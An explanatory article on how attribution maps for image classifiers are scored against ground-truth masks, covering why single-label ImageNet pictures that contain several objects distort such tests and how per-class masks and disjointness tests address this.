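# Ground-truth labels for testing image explanation methods when a picture contains several objects

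## What attribution maps are and how they are scored

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "goldfish". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from those parameters. Attribution methods partly address this problem. An attribution method takes a trained classifier, a picture and one chosen class, and gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the number the classifier returned for that class. The scores, laid over the picture as colours, form an attribution map, also called a "saliency map" or "heatmap". Such a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a predicted condition, or an engineer that a classifier reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons.

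Different methods often produce different maps for the same picture and the same classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods therefore need testing, and a widely used test compares each map with a ground truth, a record of the pixels that a good map should highlight. This record is fairly easy to draw up for a photograph of a single goldfish, but harder for a photograph of several objects.

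A classifier has one output per class, so a picture has one attribution map per class. The class whose output a map should explain is called the target class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat. Their method highlighted only the cat when the target class was "tiger cat" and only the dog when it was "boxer". An older method, Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly identical maps for both classes. They called a method class-discriminative if its map highlights only the object that belongs to the target class.

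The tester also has to choose the target class. Many studies use the true label. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, prefers the class that the classifier predicted, because testing on the true label lets the classifier's mistakes affect the evaluation of the attribution method. In one of Cai's examples, a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, which is useful information about the error even though the image contained no hammerhead.

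### Three families of method

Gradient-based methods work backwards through the network. The simplest, usually called Gradient, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this can fail, using the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

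Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual picture $x$. For a network output $F$, pixel value $i$ receives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also distributes a fixed total, the class score. It passes this score back from the output one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so the shares in every layer add up to the same total.

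Grad-CAM is the best-known activation-based method. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when the method appeared, computes stacks of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $F^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score $y_c$ over its $Z$ positions, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

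$$E_c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}} .$$

The result is a low-resolution map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. Software then stretches it to the size of the picture.

Perturbation-based methods need no access to the inside of the network. They alter the picture and record what happens to the output.

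- Occlusion slides a patch over the picture and credits each position with the drop in the class score that it causes.
- RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides random parts of the picture many times over. A pixel's importance is the average class score across the trials in which that pixel was visible.
- LIME divides the picture into small patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

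These methods require many runs of the classifier per map, and the altered pictures may look like nothing in its training data.

### Classes that compete and classes that do not

The last step of a classifier turns the raw class scores $y_c$ into probabilities, and there are two common ways to do it. A classifier trained on a single-label dataset, in which each picture carries exactly one class, normally uses the softmax function:

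$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}} .$$

The probabilities sum to one, so one class's probability can rise only if the total for the others falls. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$ for the labelled class $c$, which pushes that class's probability up and every other class's down. If the picture also shows an object that the label omits, training pushes the probability of that object's class down too.

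A multi-label dataset records every listed class that is present. A classifier for such data usually gives each class its own yes-or-no output through the sigmoid function $\sigma(y_c) = 1/(1+e^{-y_c})$. Its loss, binary cross-entropy, adds up a separate penalty for each class, with $t_c = 1$ if the class is present and 0 if it is not:

$$-\sum_c \big[\, t_c \log \sigma(y_c) + (1 - t_c)\log(1 - \sigma(y_c)) \,\big] .$$

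Suppose a three-class network gives raw scores of 5 for cat, 5 for dog and −5 for teapot. Softmax assigns cat and dog almost exactly 0.5 each. The sigmoid assigns 0.993 to each of them and 0.007 to teapot.

The choice between softmax and sigmoid loss affects the attribution maps as well as the probabilities. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax probabilities stay the same when the same amount is added to every class score. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class therefore leaves the network's predictions and loss unchanged, but it can change the attribution maps. In two such networks, the LRP maps for "bighorn" put 65.7% and 11.9% of their positive attribution in the correct part of the image. Sigmoid loss does not allow this, because raising the scores of absent classes increases the loss.

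To measure the effect, Gairola and colleagues froze networks pre-trained in various ways and trained only a new final layer on top, once with each loss. They then scored the maps on grids of pictures from different classes. When they replaced softmax cross-entropy with the per-class loss, the share of LRP's positive attribution in the correct cell rose from 52% to 92% for one network (pre-trained with DINO) and from 19% to 51% for another (CLIP). Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved, but Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks. A method can therefore score poorly on a localisation test because of how the final layer was trained.

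A related decision is whether to explain the raw score or the probability. Write $E_k$ for the Grad-CAM map of class $k$'s raw score, before the step that removes negative values. Cai derives the corresponding map for the softmax probability:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k) .$$

The map for "tiger cat" is now the evidence for the cat minus the evidence for the other classes, and anything that all the classes share cancels out. In Cai's example, Grad-CAM also highlighted the boxer when applied to the raw score for "tiger cat", but not when applied to the probability. However, the map fades to nothing when the classifier is nearly certain, because every $p_k$ in the sum approaches zero, as happened with an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*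 (2023) favours probabilities in general but makes an exception for methods prone to this fading, including Grad-CAM. With sigmoid outputs, the choice between raw scores and probabilities hardly matters for Grad-CAM, because the map for the probability is $p_c(1 - p_c)\,E_c$, which is the raw-score map multiplied by a constant that doesn't depend on any other class.

### Four scores

A test needs a mask $M$, the set of pixels that count as correct to highlight, and a single non-negative value $a_i$ for each pixel. Many methods return three signed values per pixel, one for each colour channel, which testers must combine. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried ten ways of doing this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* and reported the best one for each method and score.

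**Pointing hit.** The map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the mask:

$$\text{hit} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \arg\max_i a_i \in M, \ \text{ otherwise } 0; \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} .$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced this test as the "pointing game" in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It scores only whether the map's peak is correct. It is also easy to pass when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the middle of the picture was right 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% of the time on MS COCO, whose photographs are more crowded.

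**Mass fraction.** This is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass fraction} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i} .$$

A map scores well if it keeps attribution off everything outside the object, even if it concentrates on one small part of the object. A uniform map scores the fraction of the picture that the mask covers, so results for large and small objects are not directly comparable.

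**Rank accuracy.** Let $K$ be the number of pixels in the mask, and let $T_K$ be the $K$ pixels with the highest values:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K} .$$

Only the order of the pixels matters, so a few extreme values cannot dominate the result.

**Intersection over union (IoU).** The tester first picks a threshold and keeps the set $B$ of pixels above it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|} .$$

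A high IoU requires the highlighted region to cover the whole object and nothing more. IoU also depends on the threshold, which Selvaraju and colleagues set at 15% of the map's maximum. Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may legitimately rely on only part of an object, and they propose mass fraction (which they call "mass accuracy") and rank accuracy as scores that avoid this problem. Rank accuracy avoids it only partly, because although values can vary across the object, a perfect score still requires every pixel in the mask to outrank every pixel outside it.

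In an invented example of how far the scores can diverge, a picture has 1,000 pixels, the mask covers a dog of 100 pixels, and IoU uses the 15% threshold.

| Map | Pointing hit | Mass fraction | Rank accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 9 on 10 pixels of the dog's head, 0.1 on 100 pixels of a nearby cat, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value 1 on the whole dog, 0.1 everywhere else | 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
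| As in the row above, but with one background pixel at 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same thing happens with real methods. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain version of their method and a contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence against the target class. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC with GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% and the plain one 79.3%. When the task was to draw a box around the main object, with an IoU of 0.5 as the pass mark, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of pictures and the plain one on 38.7%. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually covering only the most distinctive part of an object.

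### What goes into the mask

All four formulas use a mask $M$ that the evaluator has to define. The evaluator chooses whether the mask is a rectangle around the object or its exact outline, and whether it includes one dog or every dog in view. Zhang and colleagues used rectangles for PASCAL VOC and outlines for MS COCO, and counted a hit on any annotated instance of the class.

It is harder to decide whether the mask should include an object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier answered "car" partly because of the road, a map that highlights the road is right about the classifier but scores lower against a mask containing only the car. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem when Integrated Gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. They could not think of an empirical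 test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) similarly object that masks drawn by people tend to measure whether an explanation looks plausible rather than whether it is true of the model.

Attribution maps can also be scored without a mask. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels in order of attribution and measure how quickly the class probability falls. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the main difficulty with such tests, which is that the probability may fall only because the network was not trained on pictures altered in this way.

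Choosing a mask is even harder when a picture contains several objects. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE on a photograph of a flock of sheep in which the classifier had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. An annotator asked to outline the cow would find none, and an annotator asked to outline the sheep would include the black one, although it had contributed little to the answer "sheep". The correct mask depends on whether it should show where the objects are or what the classifier used. For most test pictures, it is also uncertain which objects are present, because ImageNet, the usual source, labels each picture with only one class.

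## What a single label leaves out

ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that most researchers use, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers hold back for testing. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and released the result as ReImageNet. They found more than one of the 1,000 classes in 33.3% of the pictures and none of them in 3.8%. About 12% of the original labels were wrong.

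| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, which the original label names | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One listed class, but the original label names a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several listed classes, not including the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

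A test that assumes the original label is complete and correct can therefore safely use only 57% of the validation set. Among the 16,666 pictures with several classes, about half have exactly two, and 970 have six or more.

### How the other objects went missing

The gaps come from how the dataset's makers collected labels, as described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). For each class, they ran image searches in several languages and asked paid online workers whether each result contained an object of that class. They encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects. The search query thus fixed the label in advance, and workers could only confirm or reject it; they were not asked what else was in the picture.

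ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 test pictures and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. This seems to conflict with an error rate of 12%, but a wrong label can look right when it is judged on its own. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "quill". The label seems plausible until the annotator learns that "feather boa" is also on the list and is the better answer.

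The official object locations also omit unlabelled objects, because workers drew boxes around every instance of the labelled class in the validation pictures and around nothing else. If a picture labelled with a dog breed also shows a bicycle, a tester has a box only for the dog.

Volkov and colleagues reversed the procedure. Seven trained annotators studied the classes in related groups, then drew a box around each object they recognised, with suggestions from several models. At first they tried to label everything visible, including objects a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from context after zooming in. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited them to objects that stand out when a person first views the picture. Even under this rule, one picture originally labelled "computer mouse" has eight labels, including a desk, a mobile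 phone and a window shade.

The boxes are useful for testing attribution maps because they give each label a location. They are less precise than outlines, since each leaves a moderate margin around its object, and a single box may cover a group of five or more instances. In 912 of the multi-label pictures, one object accounts for all the labels because it fits more than one class name. The other 15,754, which make up 31.5% of the validation set, have at least two boxes with different labels. Some of these boxes lie inside others, such as the box for a space bar inside the box for its computer keyboard.

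### Why earlier counts were lower

Three studies from 2020 reported fewer multi-label pictures. Volkov and colleagues put the rates at 14.9% for Beyer and colleagues, 18.3% for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) and 21.6% for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020). Volkov and colleagues attribute their own higher rate to starting with exhaustive labelling. The methods of the older studies support this explanation, because in each one people judged only labels that models had proposed.

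Beyer and colleagues collected label proposals from six models and, when all six agreed with the original label, kept it without showing the picture to anyone. Human raters therefore saw only 24,889 of the 50,000 pictures, and a second object in any of the others could not be counted. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures had several labels, close to the ReImageNet figure for the whole set.

Shankar and colleagues had three researchers review the top prediction of each of 72 models on 20,000 validation pictures, so the labels could not include an object that no model ranked first. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, note that Shankar's team arrived at 30.0% for a sample of 1,000 pictures labelled by hand. Tsipras and colleagues looked beyond each model's first choice, using the top five predictions of ten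 models on 10,000 pictures. They then discarded candidates that few workers had confirmed, which typically left fewer than five per picture.

The share of pictures with several labels also depends on the classes. Household objects appear together more often than wild animals of different listed species do. In an earlier stage of the ReImageNet work, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 625 classes and left out most of the wildlife that only experts can tell apart. Of the 31,250 pictures in those classes, 37.9% had several labels. Subtracting these from the ReImageNet totals suggests a rate of roughly 26% for the remaining classes, although the annotation rules changed between the two rounds.

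Comparisons between datasets need the same caution. Anzaku and colleagues found several labels in about 48% of the pictures in ImageNetV2, a later test set that imitates the original ImageNet validation set. In Beyer and colleagues' labels for the original set, the figure is 16%. Because different teams labeled the two sets, part of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly each team labeled its pictures.

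ReImageNet doesn't cover the training pictures. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the validation set is enough to reveal systematic faults, because ImageNet's makers collected both sets in the same way. Relabelling the training set by hand would take far more work, so researchers have automated it. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to label each region of all 1.28 million training pictures, and *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026) also used large-scale automated annotation. These labels can improve training, but they are a weaker reference for testing because they carry over the classifier's mistakes.

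### Which object the label names

A single label does more harm when it leaves out the main object, as ImageNet labels sometimes do. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to pick the main object in each picture. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most workers chose something other than the ImageNet label. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph of a wedding party that is labeled "picket fence", even though the fence is in the background and a groom, a gown and a bow tie are in the foreground.

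Choosing a better main object would solve only part of the problem. ReImageNet's annotators could mark an object as "dominant" if a person would notice it immediately. They judged this by eye rather than by size, so a small hockey puck received the mark, while a doormat that filled most of its picture did not. A picture may have several dominant objects or none. Among the multi-label pictures, 668 have at least one dominant object, but the dominant objects all share a single class in only 323 of those. About half of the pictures marked so far therefore have no single main class. These counts may rise because the annotators introduced the mark partway through and are still applying it.

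Classifiers don't reliably predict the largest object's label either. Volkov and colleagues ran the models on a separate crop of each box. In about 10% of cases, a model misclassified the crop of the largest object but correctly classified another crop from the same picture. Some of this is because a picture with more boxes gives a model more chances to classify one correctly. On whole pictures with several labels, EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, predicted the largest object's label 58.8% of the time. When a second box had its own label, the model predicted that label 32.7% of the time.

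However, networks trained on ImageNet have partly learned which object the label is likely to name. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label on 29.9% of these pictures. Two strong networks matched it on 71.1%. Tsipras and colleagues found the same tendency with "pickelhaube", a spiked military helmet. Annotators regarded the military uniform as the main object, but networks still answered "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".

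### A dog and a bicycle

The mass fraction score shows how missing labels affect a test. Suppose that a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and that a network gives both classes high scores. Three invented attribution methods explain these scores:

- Method A puts 45% of its attribution on the dog, 45% on the bicycle and 10% on the background, whichever class the tester asks about.
- Method B is class-discriminative. It puts 90% on the object that belongs to the target class and 10% on the background.
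- Method C puts 90% on the dog and 10% on the background, even when the target class is "bicycle".

On a photograph of the dog alone, all three put 90% on the dog.

| Picture and mask | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone, mask on the dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog and bicycle, only the dog labelled | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog and bicycle, one merged mask over both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
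| Dog and bicycle, one mask per class: target "dog" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog and bicycle, one mask per class: target "bicycle" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The photograph of the dog alone cannot distinguish the methods because it contains no wrong object to highlight. The merged mask cannot distinguish them either, because it marks both the dog and the bicycle as worth highlighting without recording which class each belongs to. A dataset can therefore include every object and still not reveal when a method highlights the wrong one for a class.

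Labelling only the dog lowers Method A's score to 0.45, but the tester cannot tell why. A method that put 45% on the dog and 55% on the grass would get the same score for a quite different fault. Method C still passes, but it would fail if the label named the bicycle instead, so its result depends on which search query retrieved the photograph.

Only a separate mask for each class exposes both A and C. The reason is general. Take a map with values $a_i$ that stays the same for $n$ target classes, and suppose that the masks $M_1, \dots, M_n$ do not overlap. The same attribution cannot fall inside two masks at once, so

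$$\sum_{c=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{i \in M_c} a_i}{\sum_i a_i} \le 1 ,$$

and the average mass fraction over the $n$ classes is at most $1/n$. With two objects, an average above 0.5 is possible only if the map changes with the target class. Method B averages 0.90, while A and C both average 0.45. The individual scores then distinguish A, which spreads its attribution over both objects, from C, which ignores the bicycle. Pointing hits obey a similar limit, since the single highest pixel of a fixed map can lie in only one of the masks.

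The limit holds only if the masks do not overlap. A fixed map concentrated on a space bar would score well for both "space bar" and "computer keyboard", because the space bar is part of the keyboard. So a tester who uses ReImageNet's boxes should leave out pairs whose boxes overlap.

### What else a single-label test cannot check

The dog-only mask locates only one target class, but the tester can still make a map for a second class and check whether it differs from the first. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) did this with the network's top two predictions for each ImageNet picture, keeping only pictures where the top prediction was correct. They measured how many of the top 5% of pixels in each map the two maps shared. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below half.

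Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt. It also failed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues computed the maps from a different layer. These results show that the maps often barely depend on the class, but without a second mask there is no way to tell whether they should. If the first and second choices are two breeds of terrier in a picture of a single dog, both maps should highlight the dog, and a large overlap may be correct. Conversely, a method could pass by moving its second map to an irrelevant patch of grass.

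Unlabelled objects also make correct attribution look wrong. If a picture is labelled "dog" but the network's top prediction is "bicycle", a perfect map of that prediction scores zero against the dog's mask. Testers can avoid this mismatch by explaining the labelled class instead, but that may be a class to which the network gave a low probability. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) is a recent example. It presents maps alongside outlines from ImageNet-S, a set of object masks for ImageNet pictures, and the labelled class needed a probability above only 0.05 for an image to be included. It also describes its own method as keeping most attribution inside the object, and rival methods as spreading theirs into the background. When the mask covers only the labelled class, that "background" includes every other object in the picture.

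Size and position cause a further difficulty. The large, central objects that make the pointing game easy are common in classification pictures, as Arras and colleagues point out. Part of the success of always pointing at the centre follows from geometry alone. A box more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the picture contains the centre wherever it lies. For a narrower box, which spans a fraction $w \le 1/2$ of the picture's width and has a random horizontal position, the chance of covering the middle is

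$$\frac{w}{1-w} .$$

The same formula applies to height. A box one third as wide and one third as tall as the picture covers 11% of its area but contains the centre one time in four.

The boxes in ReImageNet cover 33% of the picture on average. A box of that area with the same proportions as the picture has sides 57% as long as the picture's, so it contains the centre wherever it is placed. Photographers also tend to centre their subject, which makes a box even more likely to contain that point. A high pointing score is therefore weak evidence for an attribution method unless the tester also reports the score for always pointing at the centre. Separate masks help here as well, because the centre can lie in only one of two objects that do not overlap.

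### Whether the demand is fair to the network

Arras and colleagues question whether testers should expect class-discriminative maps from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In their account, the network works as a feature detector whose layers process every relevant part of the picture in the same way for all classes. Only the final linear layer combines the resulting features into separate class scores, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. They suggest that class discrimination may be "a slightly overstated goal" for such a network, although they accept it as a goal for a network trained with multiple labels.

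Part of this argument depends on every picture in a single-label task showing just one object to recognise, but a third of the validation pictures do not. The premise still holds for the training objective, which rewards the network for naming one class however many objects the picture shows.

The more important part concerns the shared layers, and here the network's own arithmetic offers a test. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet, average each of their last feature maps $F^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then apply a linear layer with weights $w_k^c$ and a constant $b_c$. The score for class $c$ can be rearranged as a sum over positions:

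$$y_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c F^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of position $(i,j)$ to class $c$. All classes share the feature maps, as Arras and colleagues state, but each class has its own weights. If the contributions to "dog" and "bicycle" were equal at every position in every picture, the two scores would always differ by the same constant, so the network could never rank "dog" above "bicycle" in one picture and below it in another. A network that can tell the two classes apart must therefore have contributions that depend on the class.

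This does not prove that the contributions to "dog" lie on the dog. Each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the picture, and a network may use a monitor as evidence for "desktop computer" or a road as evidence for "car".

Experiments indicate that the separate scores carry information about separate objects. Beyer and colleagues found that the second and third predictions of networks trained on single labels were less accurate than the first but far better than chance, although they had thought these predictions could well be meaningless. Some of that success could come from context, since a network that recognises a desk might guess that there is also a keyboard. Anzaku and colleagues removed most of the context by pasting between two and nine cropped objects onto a black canvas. They tested 315 ImageNet networks and, for a picture with $k$ labels, compared the labels with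 each network's top $k$ predictions. The networks could still recognise several objects at once, although less accurately than in ordinary photographs. This ability varied widely, and the ten best networks had all learned from richer signals than one label per picture, such as labels for individual patches.

An attribution method can also fail to use a separation that the network provides. Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, modifies Grad-CAM. Let $\gamma_u$ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the last feature maps, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. CASE removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

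$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma .$$

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, including the three on which Grad-CAM had failed. Its overlap is smaller partly by design, because it subtracts what the classes share. Still, the pixels it selected affected the prediction. Removing the top 5% on ResNet lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with the experiment by Gairola and colleagues, in which retraining only the final layer made some methods' maps much better at picking out the right object.

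The objection therefore limits what a tester may conclude, but it does not justify returning the same map for every class. Testers cannot fairly expect a mass fraction near 1 when the network may use one object as evidence for another, or when the class being explained has a negligible score. If the network scores both classes highly, they can still compare several methods fairly on the same network and pair of objects, because any limitation of the network then applies equally to every method.

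## When two labels name one object

When a classifier gives two classes high scores, they may refer to two objects in the picture or be competing labels for one. *Peter Parker or Spiderman?* (Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2024) shows both cases with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. VGG-16 gave one ImageNet picture probabilities of 0.513 for "baseball" and 0.484 for "ballplayer", which are separate objects in the scene. It gave another picture 0.6275 for "Rhodesian ridgeback" and 0.1596 for "Labrador retriever", but both labels referred to the same dog. Good attribution maps should therefore differ between "baseball" and "ballplayer" but not between the two breeds.

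### Several valid labels for one object

Recording more labels per picture doesn't establish whether it contains several objects, because two labels may describe the same object. Beyer and colleagues gave several labels to 29% of the pictures they re-annotated, including some pictures of one object that fits several classes. For example, they list both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" for the same pair of glasses. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, trace these two labels to WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet took its classes. WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires, but that definition got lost during data collection, and both classes were filled with pictures of sunglasses.

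Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 problematic classes into 48 groups according to how the classes relate. Volkov and colleagues later gave the ReImageNet annotators rules for handling such relations:

| Relation | Example | What the annotators record | Resulting masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | laptop, notebook computer | One of the two, which scoring treats as equivalent | Identical |
| One class includes the other | agaric, mushroom | The specific class; the general one is automatic | Identical |
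| Two independent descriptions | cardigan, wool | Both, on one box | Identical |
| Part and whole | space bar, computer keyboard | Both | One inside the other |
| Separate things often seen together | microphone, stage | Both | May or may not overlap |

The woollen cardigan is the most awkward case for a tester. Its two labels, "cardigan" and "wool", are both correct, and neither implies the other. Because they share a box, a map that ignores the target class scores equally well for both. But the shared box doesn't mean the two maps should be the same, since a network might recognise the cardigan by its buttons and the wool by the texture of a sleeve.

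Labels that are near-synonyms have less to distinguish them. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, on the training pictures labelled "laptop". It classified 44.6% of them as "notebook" and 35.8% as "laptop".

Tsipras and colleagues tried to separate the two cases during annotation by asking workers to choose one label per distinct object. If one worker chooses "soccer ball" and "Scotch terrier" while another chooses "soccer ball" and "toy terrier", the researchers infer that the picture shows two objects and that the two breeds are rival names for one of them. This shows how many objects people see, but only an experiment on the network can show whether its scores for two labels depend on the same pixels.

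### Disjoint and overlapping labels

Mummani and colleagues base their definitions on what happens when someone blacks out part of the picture. Let $p_c(x)$ be the softmax probability of class $c$ for picture $x$, let $x_S$ be the same picture with the set of pixels $S$ blacked out, and let $\delta$ be a small number such as 0.2. The set $S$ is a **δ-attribution** for class $c$ if blacking it out leaves at most a fraction $\delta$ of that class's probability:

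$$p_c(x_S) \le \delta\, p_c(x) .$$

Two classes are **δ-disjoint** if each has its own set of pixels, the sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ do not overlap, and blacking out either set removes most of one class's probability while leaving most of the other's:

$$p_1(x_{S_1}) \le \delta\, p_1(x), \qquad p_2(x_{S_1}) \ge (1-\delta)\, p_2(x),$$
$$p_2(x_{S_2}) \le \delta\, p_2(x), \qquad p_1(x_{S_2}) \ge (1-\delta)\, p_1(x) .$$

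Two classes are **δ-overlapping** if they are not δ-disjoint and a single set $S$ is a δ-attribution for both:

$$p_1(x_S) \le \delta\, p_1(x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_2(x_S) \le \delta\, p_2(x) .$$

The requirement for a shared set $S$ excludes very few pairs, since blacking out the whole picture would normally lower the scores of both classes. Whether two labels count as naming one object therefore depends almost entirely on whether the pair fails to be disjoint.

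### The ballplayer and the ridgeback

To find the sets, Mummani and colleagues combine two existing tools:

1. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a value for each of the two classes.
2. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects and their parts, divides the picture into segments. Averaging the pixel values within each segment gives a ranking of the segments for each class.
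3. The procedure divides each segment's value by the highest segment value for the same class, then assigns the segment to the class for which the result is larger.
4. It blacks out one class's segments in order of rank until that class has lost enough probability, and checks that the other class has kept enough. It then does the same for the other class.

With $\delta = 0.2$, the procedure reached its target for "baseball" at the 19th segment, when the label's probability had fallen from 0.513 to 0.098, below the limit of 0.103. The probability of "ballplayer" had to stay at or above 0.387, and it rose from 0.484 to 0.797. Blacking out the ballplayer's segments met the corresponding conditions, so the two labels are δ-disjoint.

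The probability of "ballplayer" rose because softmax probabilities sum to 1, and "baseball" had lost most of its probability. This makes the test lenient, since a class can lose evidence and still gain probability. That seems to have happened here. In the published results, the other 998 classes had a combined probability of about 0.003 before the blackout and 0.105 after it, so the odds of "ballplayer" against all of them fell from over 100:1 to under 8:1.

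If the search for disjoint sets fails, the procedure tests for overlap. It blacks out segments in the order of one class's ranking until both probabilities have fallen far enough, repeats this with the other class's ranking, and keeps the segments that both runs removed. For the dog, blacking out nine segments from the ridgeback ranking cut the probability of "Rhodesian ridgeback" from 0.6275 to 0.0008 and that of "Labrador retriever" from 0.1596 to 0.0135. Blacking out only the segments common to both runs also lowered both probabilities far enough, so the procedure classed the pair as δ-overlapping.

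Mummani and colleagues tested both outcomes on a picture of a bee and a spider. With Inception-v3, another convolutional network, they found "garden spider" and "bee" to be disjoint, and "garden spider" and "barn spider" to be overlapping. Both results are correct, but the first used $\delta = 0.4$ and the second used 0.2. A larger $\delta$ loosens all four conditions for disjointness, so two labels that overlap at 0.2 may be disjoint at 0.4.

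In another picture, the procedure found "moving van" disjoint from a second label, although the picture contains no moving van. Disjointness shows that two scores depend on different pixels, but not that two objects are present. The labels for the cardigan and its wool could also be found disjoint if the network uses different parts of the garment for each. Mummani and colleagues also report that the method often does poorly on classes with very low probabilities, and they give worked examples rather than a success rate.

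### Why disjointness is easier to prove

The sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ serve as a certificate for the claim that two labels are δ-disjoint. Anyone can check the claim by running the network on the original picture and the two altered ones and testing the four inequalities, without knowing about Integrated Gradients or how the sets were chosen. A poor attribution method may fail to find suitable sets, but any sets that satisfy the inequalities are valid regardless of how they were found.

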